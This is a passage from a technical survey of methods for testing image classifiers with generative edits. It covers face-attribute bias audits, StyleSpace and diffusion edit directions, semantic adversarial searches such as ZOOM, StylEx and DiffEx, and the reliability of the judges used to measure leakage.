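All of these comparisons rely on attribute classifiers, and Wu and colleagues warn that the classifiers are entangled too. Their lipstick classifier detected lipstick on women but could miss it on a man who was clearly wearing it, and their grey-hair classifier detected grey hair on men but could miss it on women. Both were trained on photographs in which lipstick appears mostly on women and grey hair mostly on men.

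Their remedy is to ignore whether the logit is positive or negative and use only how much it changes. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the lipstick classifier computes

logit = 2 × lipstick + 3 × feminine appearance − 4

with both quantities between 0 and 1. A man wearing lipstick gets −2, so the classifier answers "no lipstick", while a woman wearing the same lipstick gets +1. Adding the lipstick raises the logit by 2 in both cases, so the change measures the edit correctly.

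The remedy fails when the edit also changes the other attribute that raises the judge's lipstick logit. If an edit raises feminine appearance by 0.5 without changing the lips, the lipstick logit rises by 1.5, and the tester records leakage that didn't happen. The measurement would also be wrong if the classifier responded more strongly to lipstick on women than on men, but the error would be in the size of a real change.

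Wu and colleagues also regenerated faces from unchanged codes, varying only the random noise behind details such as hair texture. The logits still moved slightly, so a measured leak has to exceed this baseline. Measurements can also be unreliable when edits are very strong. Meißner and colleagues increased a smile step by step on 1,000 faces, and the average smile logit rose up to a strength of about 2 and then declined. The classifier had not seen such extreme smiles in training. A tester who relied on the classifier would wrongly conclude that the strongest edits were weaker than the moderate ones.

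### Directions in a diffusion model

Diffusion models have no StyleSpace, but testers can edit one of their internal layers in a similar way. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) added a direction to the values in the deepest layer of the denoising network at every step of generation. They found each direction with the difference-of-means method, comparing the generated faces that a CelebA attribute classifier scored highest and lowest.

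They then edited smile, glasses, age, gender and hat, and measured the effects with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For glasses, they compared "A person wearing glasses" with "A person". They repeated the test after projecting the other four attributes' directions out of each edit direction. Each cell below gives the change in CLIP's score before and after the projection, averaged over ten runs of 100 faces.

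| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

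The original directions were badly entangled. The glasses edit changed the age and gender scores about twice as much as it changed the glasses score. After projection, every edit had its largest effect on its own attribute, and the average effect on the other attributes fell from 0.36 to 0.12. Projection also shortens a direction, which weakens the edit and would by itself reduce the effect on other attributes. But the average effect on the intended attribute fell only from 0.48 to 0.41, so weaker edits explain little of the improvement.

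Some leakage remained after the projection. The glasses edit's effect on the hat score rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost equal to its effect of 0.38 on the glasses score. The age edit also still moved the glasses score by 0.38. The scores alone can't show whether the projection failed to remove these attributes from the image or CLIP associates old age with glasses and glasses with hats.

### How well current editors keep the rest of the picture

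Many newer editors have no named controls, and the user types an instruction instead. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, observe that even "add glasses" subtly alters a person's hair and skin. They measured such changes on 600 edits by outlining the object that was supposed to change and averaging the pixel differences everywhere else. FLUX.1 Kontext-dev, an open editor from 2025, scored 0.204. After they trained it to avoid unrequested changes, its score fell by 8.4%, to 0.187. Some of the remaining difference may be harmless, since a slight shift of the whole picture also counts.

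The problem persists in other work from 2026. In *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), the editor Qwen-Image-Edit altered a woman's appearance when given an unrelated instruction. That would be serious leakage in a test of a face classifier. In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 16 leading editors on 1,200 edits and concluded that current models still get the scope of an instruction wrong.

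Small unrequested changes accumulate over a series of edits, which makes it harder for testers to combine several changes. *ACEdit* (2026) measures preservation after ten edits in a row, on a scale from 1 to 5. The unmodified editor scored 3.03, and a version designed to resist this drift scored 3.85.

Measures of preservation can also give conflicting results for the same editor. The training that reduced Chen, Huang and colleagues' pixel measure by 8.4% barely changed a consistency score from a vision-language model, which went from 8.36 to 8.31 out of 10. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy. A selective version of its method significantly lowered structural similarity, a pixel-based measure, but GPT-4.1's preservation scores did not drop significantly. The differences may have been trivial, or GPT-4.1 may have failed to detect real ones. This matters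 for testing because a classifier responds to pixels, including differences that may not affect a vision-language model's score.

### What each judge can detect

Attribute classifiers are fast, and their logits register small changes, but only in the attributes they were trained on. They also inherit mistakes in the training labels. In *Semi-supervised Image Attribute Editing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dogan and Keles (2019) sampled CelebA images whose codes lay at the weak end of an attribute's range. Most did not visibly have the attribute, although CelebA labelled them as having it, and some faces labelled "smiling" were not smiling.

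If the judge and the classifier under test have learned the same mistakes, the check is circular and can make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose both learned from CelebA to treat flushed cheeks as a sign of smiling. A tester reddens the cheeks without changing the mouth, and the smile classifier's logit rises, revealing the kind of spurious feature the test was meant to find. But when the tester checks the edit for leakage, the judge's smile score rises too, so the tester blames the edit and discards the finding.

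Meißner and colleagues avoided the most obvious circularity by scoring their directions with a new classifier instead of the one they had used to find them. Both classifiers were trained on CelebA, so they probably shared some errors. Haas and colleagues went further by finding directions with a CelebA classifier and judging them with CLIP, which was trained on different data.

CLIP can score any attribute that a caption can describe, including attributes that no data set has labels for. But it scores the whole picture against the caption, so associations between attributes can affect the result. The score may also saturate. In Haas and colleagues' table, four of the five original edits changed the gender score by the same 0.66, which suggests that the score had reached its limit and could no longer show which edit had the largest unintended effect on gender.

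A vision-language model can list changes that nobody named in advance, but it makes mistakes even with simple images. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of model on rendered scenes with up to three conspicuous unrequested changes. The smallest model counted the changes correctly 40% of the time and the largest 70%. When there were no such changes, the smallest still reported 0.8 on average. The model used as a judge was also easy to exploit. When they trained an editor only to minimise the unintended changes the judge listed, the editor learned to output noise, for which the judge listed none. Jiang and colleagues found that models' judgements matched people's more often when the task was to choose the better of two edits than when it was to score each one. Even so, GPT-5.1 matched the experts' choice on only 77% of 3,506 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. A smaller model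 trained for the task reached 82%.

People can spot changes that no one listed, and their reading of the image decides whether its label is still valid. But they may not look for leakage unless asked. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that someone glancing at an edit cares mainly about whether it looks good and follows the instruction, and seldom about small changes elsewhere. Their own preference study has this limitation because it asked ten students which edit was better overall. The relabelling of CelebA showed that people are also poor judges of vague attributes such as high cheekbones, so they cannot reliably say whether an edit has changed one.

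## Experiments with attributes named in advance

In the simplest attribute tests, the tester lists the attributes in advance. Some tests apply the same edit to many faces and average the change in the classifier's output. Others search, separately for each face, for a combination of the listed edits that flips the prediction.

The average change in logit describes a general tendency and can hide the rare failures that a search is designed to find. Suppose, as an invented example, that adding eyeglasses lowers one classifier's logit by 0.5 on every face. It lowers a second classifier's logit by 10 on one face in twenty and has no effect on the rest. The average change is −0.5 for both. But if every face starts with a logit of 2 in favor of the correct answer, the first classifier makes no errors and the second fails on 5% of faces.

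### The average response to one edit

Denton and colleagues measured average responses in their audit of a smile classifier. They trained a GAN on CelebA photographs at 128×128 pixels, with latent codes of 128 numbers. They trained an encoder to recover the code of a generated image, then used it to find codes for CelebA's labelled photographs. They fitted the edit directions, each of length one, from these codes as described earlier. The classifier was right on 89.3% of test photographs. It missed 6.9% of the smiles and reported a smile on 14.4% of the faces without one.

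As faces moved along the directions, the smile score changed roughly in proportion to the distance. *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, an earlier version of the paper, also gives the share of predictions that flipped after one full step.

| Edit towards | Not smiling → smiling | Smiling → not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
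| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Lipstick had the largest effect: the classifier switched to "smiling" on 16.3% of the faces it had previously called not smiling.

Denton and colleagues checked that the classifier's output does not change erratically between nearby codes. They took pairs of generated faces classified as smiling and generated new faces from random points on the line between the two codes. The classifier labelled 98% of the new faces as smiling too, and the same test on non-smiling faces gave the same result. The smallest rates in the table are therefore hard to distinguish from the background rate of about 2%, but those from 7.0% upwards are well above it.

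The researchers inspected the edited faces and found that many edits left the mouth unchanged, but the edit for high cheekbones altered it, so they drew no conclusion about bias from that edit.

Error rates on real photographs provide another check. If makeup raises the smile score, the classifier should report more false smiles on faces with heavy makeup and miss fewer real ones. It reported false smiles on 19.0% of those faces, against 12.3% of the others, and missed 4.1% of their real smiles, against 9.8%. The error rates for lipstick and facial hair also fit the edits. The rates for youth fit only partly. The edit towards youth lowered the smile score, and the classifier reported fewer false smiles on young faces (13.4% against 17.7%). But it also missed fewer of their real smiles (6.5% against 8.2%), when a lower score should make it miss more.

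This agreement doesn't show that each attribute has its own effect. Facial hair lowers the score, while makeup and lipstick raise it. Denton and colleagues say that such gender-typical features remain entangled in their generator. Five of the table's six rows could therefore reflect a single response to masculine or feminine appearance.

### Matched faces with labels from people

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, object that audits like this one assume the generator can change one attribute at a time. Such a generator would need unbiased training data, which is rarely available. They accept imperfect edits and pay people to record what each edited face actually shows.

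They tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a data set designed to reduce imbalances between groups. Their test images come in grids, called transects, in which several attributes vary together:

1. People rate 5,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 generator, and a linear model fits a flat boundary in latent space for each attribute.
2. A random code moves to a point that lies on the boundaries of all the chosen attributes at once, which gives a face that is neutral in each of them.
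3. From there the code takes steps along each attribute's direction, after a projection that removes overlap with the other directions.

Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 transects, each containing eight matched faces that cover every combination of two levels of skin colour, hair length and gender. The projection visibly helped with hair, because without it, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

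The experiment used human raters for three reasons. If a classifier had supplied the labels for fitting the directions, its own biases would have entered the test. The edits also didn't always work, and raters sometimes saw a man where the generator was supposed to produce a woman. Finally, a synthetic face has no true gender or age, so the only available standard is how people perceive it. For every image, five raters answered each of eight questions, seven about attributes and one about whether the image looked fake. The 520,000 ratings took about 10 hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. Removing fake-looking and ambiguous faces left 5,713 of the 8,000 images.

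Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the results with those from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits from six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in 2018 to test three commercial gender classifiers, which made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their own classifiers on their copy of the benchmark.

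On the matched faces the pattern was different. Both classifiers still made more errors on women, and more on women with short hair than on women with long hair, but changing the skin colour had no consistent effect. To separate the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts errors from the raters' labels:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face belongs to a category, such as "short hair", and 0 otherwise. A coefficient β of 0.7 would mean that belonging to the category doubles the odds of an error. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant coefficients, but skin colour had a negligible one.

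Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this result to a correlation between hair length and skin colour in the benchmark, where almost no light-skinned women have short hair. The classifiers do fail more often on the benchmark's dark-skinned women, but if short hair is the cause, adding more dark-skinned women to the training data is not the best remedy. The researchers instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

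The finding about skin colour is less secure than the one about short hair. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so the formula could not correct for them. A classifier that associates earrings with women would then make fewer errors on dark-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the photographs. Lengthening men's hair also added beards, which may be why long hair did not increase the errors on men. Balakrishnan and colleagues report both problems. They also point out that the formula assumes the attributes' effects add up, and that their error rates for combinations of skin colour and hair length do not quite fit this assumption.

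*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. For these systems, human annotators also have to confirm the identities in the synthetic data set.

### Searching for a failure on each face

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measured robustness by searching. They used a Fader Network, a generator that encodes a photograph and rebuilds it from the code plus a separate list of attribute values. Its training removes information about the listed attributes from the code, so the generator has to take that information from the list. Both the generator and the classifier stay fixed during the search, which changes only the attribute values:

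1. Rebuild the photograph and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of the other class.
2. Calculate how a small change in each attribute value would affect the margin.
3. Change the values in the direction that reduces the margin.
4. Repeat until the prediction flips or the search reaches its limit of steps.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* reports running the search on 500 CelebA test photographs, against a gender classifier with a reported accuracy of 99.7% (95.6% in the supplement). Accuracy fell to 52% when only the eyeglasses were edited, 35% when only the age was edited, and 14% when only the shape of the nose was edited.

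Joshi and colleagues also tried ten random settings for each photograph and kept the most damaging one. Accuracy was still 89% for eyeglasses, 96% for age and 90% for the nose, so most settings were harmless. A tester who sampled settings at random would have judged the classifier robust to changes in age, even though the search found a damaging setting for about two thirds of the faces.

A Fader Network can edit only the attributes it has learned from labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, let the tester define attributes in words. Their tool, ZOOM, subtracts CLIP's numerical representation of "a face" from that of "a face with eyeglasses". A table of how each StyleSpace channel affects CLIP's representation of the generated image then converts the difference into an edit direction. ZOOM searches for a strength wᵢ for each attribute, and the total edit is

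w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N

where each direction d has a length of one. The search tries to flip the prediction while meeting two other goals: keeping the image's structure similar to the original, and keeping CLIP's judgement of the target attribute unchanged. The second goal prevents a test of an eyeglasses classifier from simply removing the glasses.

ZOOM can also search along one attribute at a time and rank the attributes by sensitivity:

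sensitivity = average of |f(original) − f(edited)|

Here f is a probability. This average ignores the sign of the change, so opposite responses can't cancel out as they can in Denton and colleagues' average. It also uses the most damaging strength found for each image. A cat/dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, and an eyeglasses classifier to bushy eyebrows. Luo and colleagues rescale the scores for each classifier, so the attribute with the tallest bar in their charts is the most influential on the list but may still have only a small effect.

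To check the rankings, Luo and colleagues trained classifiers with known faults. They trained one age classifier on 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without them, and only 100 faces of each other combination. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs first, but this was an easy case because bangs agreed with age in 99% of the images. Bangs also came first when they repeated the test with AttGAN, a generator trained on labels for 15 attributes. The measured sensitivity to the other attributes was lower with AttGAN, which they attribute to its better disentanglement. Some of the lower-ranked effects in ZOOM may therefore be leakage between attributes.

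Luo and colleagues measured leakage between attributes with a confusion matrix, a table that records how editing each attribute changes CLIP's scores for all of them. Over 1,000 images, each edit mostly changed its own attribute. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because CLIP also defined the edit directions and helped constrain the search. If CLIP confuses two attributes, the edits and the check can share the mistake. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume CLIP is free of bias.

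### How far an edit may go

Searches find more failures when they allow stronger edits, but a strong enough edit can change the correct answer or ruin the picture. Joshi and colleagues let the attribute values in their Fader Network range from −3 to 3, where a positive value means the attribute is present. Some of the resulting faces had severe artefacts, although the classifier was still right on the examples they show.

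Joshi and colleagues compared their edits with methods that change pixels directly, allowing each pixel to change by as much as it did in their strongest attribute edits. Accuracy was 14% and 1% under two attribute searches, and ranged from 91.6% under a simple pixel method to 0% under the most effective one. They conclude that attribute edits are comparable to the best pixel-level methods.

The size of the allowance makes this comparison almost meaningless. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and each could change by up to 1.74. A change of at most 1 is enough to turn any picture into a blank grey square, which no classifier could label correctly for both genders. An accuracy of 91.6% under that allowance shows that the simple pixel method searched poorly, and is little evidence of the classifier's robustness.

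Luo and colleagues asked 34 people, in two groups, whether the original labels still fit ZOOM's edited images. The groups said yes for 94.1% and 90.8% of the faces, and for 89.9% and 88.3% of the animals. Up to about one flip in ten may therefore have been a reasonable response to a changed image. Such flips are probably more common for some classifiers than for others. For example, adding a beard can make someone look older, so an age classifier that changes its answer may be right.

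The search method also affects the trade-off between flipping predictions and keeping the edited images similar to the originals. With one way of updating the edit strengths, ZOOM flipped 67.2% of an age classifier's predictions, and the edited images had a structural similarity of 0.57 to the originals, where 1 means identical. With another, it flipped 50.2%, but the similarity was 0.81.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, set explicit limits. They tested face recognition models, which match a picture to one of many known people, so an edit must leave the person recognisable. They edited five attributes in StyleGAN's W space and gave each a limit ε: 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile and 0.2 for gender. A combined edit with changes δ must satisfy

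(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

A change of 0.4 in the smile uses a quarter of this allowance, since (0.4/0.8)² = 0.25. The remaining three quarters would permit an eyeglasses change of up to 0.43. The codes that satisfy the condition form the "identity-preserving neighbourhood" of a face.

They searched the neighbourhoods of 5,000 generated people, with a database of 100,000 to match against. The three models still identified 84.9%, 76.9% and 71.0% of the people correctly. To see which attributes mattered, they measured how much of the permitted change each successful edit used on each attribute. Eyeglasses had the largest share for all three models, and smile and gender had the two smallest.

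These results depend on the limits on edit size, which Pérez and colleagues chose by looking at StyleGAN's output and judging whether the faces still belonged to the same person. When they raised the limits from a quarter of the standard size to eight times it, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 4.1%. They warn that edits beyond the standard limit could change the person's identity. Gender may also rank low partly because its strict limit allowed the search to change it only slightly. A panel that judged identity, as in the face recognition benchmark above, would better support the limits.

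### What more attributes add

Adding attributes to the list usually increased the number of failures. Luo and colleagues started with bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose, then added three more one at a time. The table shows the share of predictions that flipped.

| Attributes searched | Age classifier | Big-lips classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| + beard | 72.1% | 90.1% |
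| + smiling | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| + lipstick | 91.0% | 94.1% |

The age classifier was 86.1% accurate on CelebA photographs and the big-lips classifier only 74.4%, so neither was a strong model.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar effect. Their figures below are the accuracy that remained after the search, so lower numbers mean more failures.

| Attributes searched | Gender classifier | Age classifier |
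|---|---|---|
| One | 14–52% | 48–70% |
| Three, in one generator | 1–3% | 7–28% |
| Three, in a chain of generators | 18–20% | 30–42% |

The rows differ in more than the number of attributes, because each used separately trained generators and the chains produced blurrier images. A comparison within AttGAN is less affected by these differences. The gender classifier's accuracy was 70.4% with five attributes, and adding the eyebrows reduced it to 39.4%.

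To study the effect in a simpler setting, Joshi and colleagues derived a bound for a linear classifier. Images of two classes scatter around the averages θ and −θ with standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x, where w has a length of one. An edit may move an image x along k directions, provided that no pixel changes by more than ε. The probability that some permitted edit causes an error is then at most

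exp(−(w·θ − kcε)² / 2σ²)

where c depends on the classifier and the edit directions. The term w·θ is the average margin. Each direction can reduce it by at most cε, so k directions together can reduce it by at most kcε. The rest of the formula limits how often random scatter exceeds the margin that remains. (The bound requires that kcε be no larger than w·θ.)

If the average margin is 3σ, cε is 0.2σ and c stays the same as directions are added, the bound is about 1% with no edits, 14% with five directions and 61% with ten. Because the bound is an upper limit, its rise weakens the guarantee but does not prove that failures increase. In a simulation with a small neural network, though, Joshi and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as they added directions. The supplement restates the bound with √k in place of k, but its proof gives k.

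The extra failures are harder to explain. If a one-attribute edit flips a prediction, then barring leakage, only that attribute could be responsible, but when ZOOM edits eight attributes at once, any of 255 combinations could be. The size of each edit doesn't reliably show which attributes mattered, because a small change in one may affect the prediction more than a large change in another.

Undoing the edits one at a time can fail to identify which ones are needed to change the prediction. Suppose, in an invented case, that a face starts with a margin of 2.0 and four edits each reduce it by 0.8. Together they leave a margin of −1.2. Undoing any one edit raises the margin only to −0.4, so the prediction is still wrong and none of the four seems necessary. But no single edit or pair of edits is enough to flip the prediction. Any three of the four are enough, and finding this requires testing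 combinations.

Luo and colleagues' table also can't show how much each added attribute contributes on its own. Smiling added 15 percentage points for the age classifier when it was added after the beard, but its contribution might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

### How close the searches come to the worst case

A search that finds no failure may have been too weak, and the published results show signs of this. Adding lipstick to the list of attributes reduced the flip rate on the big-lips classifier from 96.3% to 94.1%. A perfect search could not do worse with a longer list, because it could leave the new attribute unchanged. Luo and colleagues' results also depend on how long they searched. With all eight attributes, ZOOM flipped 80.5% of the age classifier's predictions after 25 steps, 91.0% after 100 and 92.9% after 200.

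Joshi and colleagues had similar trouble with AttGAN. Their optimised search over five attributes left the gender classifier's accuracy at 70.4%, but the worst of ten random settings reduced it to 32.8%, so the search had missed many failures.

The gap was largest in face recognition. Besides the search described above, Pérez and colleagues used one that looks for the smallest edit that causes a wrong match. It eventually found a wrong match for all 5,000 people, but for the best model only three of those edits lay within the identity-preserving neighbourhood, where the first search had found about 755. With the second search alone, the model would have seemed almost perfectly robust within that neighbourhood.

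A mathematical guarantee avoids this weakness. Pérez and colleagues built a smoothed version of each model, which averages its outputs over many random edits of the same face. If the random edits have standard deviation σ in every attribute direction, the smoothed model's answer provably stays the same for any combined edit shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the most likely person and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 1.28σ.

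The guarantee covered the whole neighbourhood for few of the people Pérez and colleagues tested. The method may be unable to prove robustness that exists, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original, so their conclusion that stronger searches could make the models fail doesn't follow. The true worst case lies between what the searches found and what the guarantee rules out, which is a wide range for these models.

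### Searching freely and describing the result with a list

All of these searches can find only failures that the listed attributes can produce. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use the list only to describe the failure afterwards. Their search may change any part of the latent code. It repeatedly applies

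z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where the gradient ∇f(G(z)) is the direction in latent space that raises the classifier's score fastest, and η is a small step size. To lower the score, the search moves the opposite way. It stops when the score reaches a target, such as 0.75 for a face that started below 0.5. A separate predictor g for each named attribute then measures what changed:

change in attribute = g(edited image) − g(original image)

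Researchers trained a StyleGAN3 generator on CelebA and fitted the attribute predictors to the latent codes of 10,000 photographs. They then tested classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, averaging the results over 100 edited faces for each. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the features most associated with youth, attractiveness and femininity.

The list still limits how the tester can describe the changes the search finds. In one edit that flipped the gender classifier, the person's hair became much shorter, but none of the attribute scores measured this because CelebA has no label for hair length. Wavy hair was the closest available label, which Goldwasser and Hooker think is why it ranked highly for gender.

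The scores also don't show which change flipped the prediction. If an edit adds lipstick and narrows the nose, both scores rise even if the classifier responds only to the lipstick. To identify the cause, the tester would have to apply each change separately, which is again a test of named attributes. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest restricting each step of the search to the directions of the named attributes, so that the labels account for the whole change. Pérez and colleagues already restrict their search this way. With CelebA's labels, such a search would have no direction for hair length and could change it only by leakage.

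## Experiments that search the generator's controls first and name them afterwards

To avoid being limited to a fixed list of attributes, some testers first search the generator's controls for the ones that change the classifier's output most, then look at the edited images to decide what each one changes in the image. They don't have to guess the important attributes in advance, and they only have to name the few controls that affect the classifier instead of thousands. However, the search may return a control that has no simple name, and it cannot find an attribute for which the generator has no control.

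### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) used a method called StylEx to search the individual channels of StyleSpace, then named the ones they found. An ordinary StyleGAN may have no channel for the detail a classifier depends on, because the classifier plays no part in its training. When Lang and colleagues trained a generator on photographs of the retina without the classifier, it produced only images of the "healthy" class, so no edit could show what the classifier treats as disease.

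StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a code w. The generator receives w together with the classifier's output C(x) and rebuilds the photograph as x′. Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv penalises images that the discriminator classifies as fake, and L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that makes the generator respond evenly to changes in the code. L_rec measures how much x′ differs from x, and L_cls measures how much the classifier's output on x′ differs from its output on x. L_cls therefore penalises the generator for leaving out a small lesion that the classifier relies on.

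A search called AttFind then looks for influential channels. For a target class such as "cat", it starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class:

1. Raise and lower each channel of S in every image, one channel at a time, and record the change in the "cat" logit.
2. Average the changes over the images, and discard any channel that raises the logit in both directions.
3. Keep the channel and direction with the largest average.
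4. Remove the images on which that one change raised the logit by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest.

The last step helps the search find more than one cause. If an eyeglasses channel accounts for 70% of the images, the search picks its next channel using only the other 30%, so an attribute that affects a minority of faces can still be selected.

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers that were at least 95% accurate. They took 1,000 random images for each classifier and measured how many predictions they could flip by changing up to ten of the channels the search found. They also ran the search on an ordinary StyleGAN2, and tried the channels that Wu and colleagues' ranking selects.

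| Classifier | StylEx | Same search, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference on leaves and retinas but almost none on faces, so a tester of face classifiers can use an existing generator. The low figures in the last column are less informative, because Wu and colleagues designed their ranking to find channels for known attributes, not channels that influence a classifier.

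In the cat and dog experiment, changing ten channels flipped a quarter of the predictions, while flipping 94% took 40, so a test that changes only a few channels can miss many of the flips. But when an image differs from the original in up to 40 ways, it is hard to tell what caused the flip.

A flip in this experiment is also not necessarily a failure. The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, and the leading channels matched known signs of disease. A good classifier should change its answer when those signs appear. Lang and colleagues say they want to explain what a classifier has learned, right or wrong, and StylEx does not check label validity. Anyone using it as a test has to separate the legitimate influences from the spurious ones afterwards.

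### Can people name what the search finds?

Lang and colleagues checked this with two user studies. In one, people watched two animations of the same channel changing, then had to pick a third animation of that channel from a pair. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. With channels from Wu and colleagues' ranking, the range was 65% to 91%.

In the other study, people described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier. For every StylEx channel but one, all the descriptions had a word in common. The same was true of fewer than half of the channels from Wu and colleagues' ranking. This is good evidence that people notice the same change. It is weak evidence about leakage, because people were asked for only the most prominent change and would not have mentioned a smaller one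 elsewhere in the face.

Other researchers have only partly reproduced these results. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, used the only trained model Lang and colleagues had released, which was for the age classifier, and found the same four leading attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. But for one face they got a probability of 39%, compared with 17% in the original paper. They could not check the other classifiers, because Lang and colleagues were unable to share their training code and a high-resolution StyleGAN can take about 40 days to train on a single graphics processor.

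A separate replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on smaller images and ran a study with 54 people. It found that the attributes were distinct and recognisable "to a certain degree", and that image quality fell as more attributes changed at once, which is another reason for caution about flips that need many channels. The evidence for the retinal and leaf results, where training with the classifier mattered most, still comes mainly from the original experiments.

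Lang and colleagues later applied StylEx to retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs, and chest X-rays to suggest which visible features might carry information about a patient's health or demographic group. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses, notes that the method is not designed to infer causes.

### DiffEx: a list of names from a language model

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier and a person to name each channel. It also works better on pictures of a single subject than on whole scenes. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) tried to remove these limits with DiffEx, which edits images with Stable Diffusion XL, a general text-to-image diffusion model.

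DiffEx doesn't search a set of unnamed channels, so it needs names at the start. GPT-4 looks at a few example images and writes a list of attributes in up to three levels, such as accessories, then headwear, then beanie. An editing tool applies an attribute s to a set of images, and DiffEx computes its influence:

I(s) = |average logit after the edit − average logit before it|

The method therefore only partly reverses the usual order of naming attributes first and then searching. The tester no longer chooses the attributes, but the search can rank only those GPT-4 has listed. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss features in specialised fields.

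Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a form of beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the most influential broad groups, splits each into its sub-attributes, and keeps a sub-attribute only if it has more influence than its parent. This saves time, but dropping weak attributes early can miss combinations that have a strong effect. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), the first version of the paper, adding a hairband or changing the lip colour hardly affected an age classifier, but doing both made it classify the face as much younger.

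The formula for influence also changed between the two versions. The 2024 version averages the size of the change on each image, while the published version averages the logits before taking the difference. Under the new formula, rises on some images can cancel falls on others, as they can in Denton and colleagues' average.

In one useful result from DiffEx, adding a collar made a classifier more likely to call an animal a dog, probably because more of the dogs in its training photographs wore collars. Other results are harder for a tester to use. The highest-ranked attribute for a retinal disease classifier was "glaucoma", which is itself a disease, so editing it changes the correct answer along with the image.

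Kazimi and colleagues argue that DiffEx covers a wider range of attributes than StylEx. For each kind of image, their comparison lists ten attributes for DiffEx and three to eight for StylEx. However, the StylEx column includes only attributes that Lang and colleagues mentioned, and their search may have been able to find others.

People reportedly understood DiffEx better than StylEx or Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions a classifier relies on. Thirty-five participants chose which of four attributes explained an edited picture of a bird, and they were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. According to the 2024 version, the DiffEx participants saw the attribute's name next to the picture, while the StylEx participants saw only the picture, so the result shows the value of a printed name more than the quality of the edits. When 50 other people rated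 how well the edits changed only the intended attribute, the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces.

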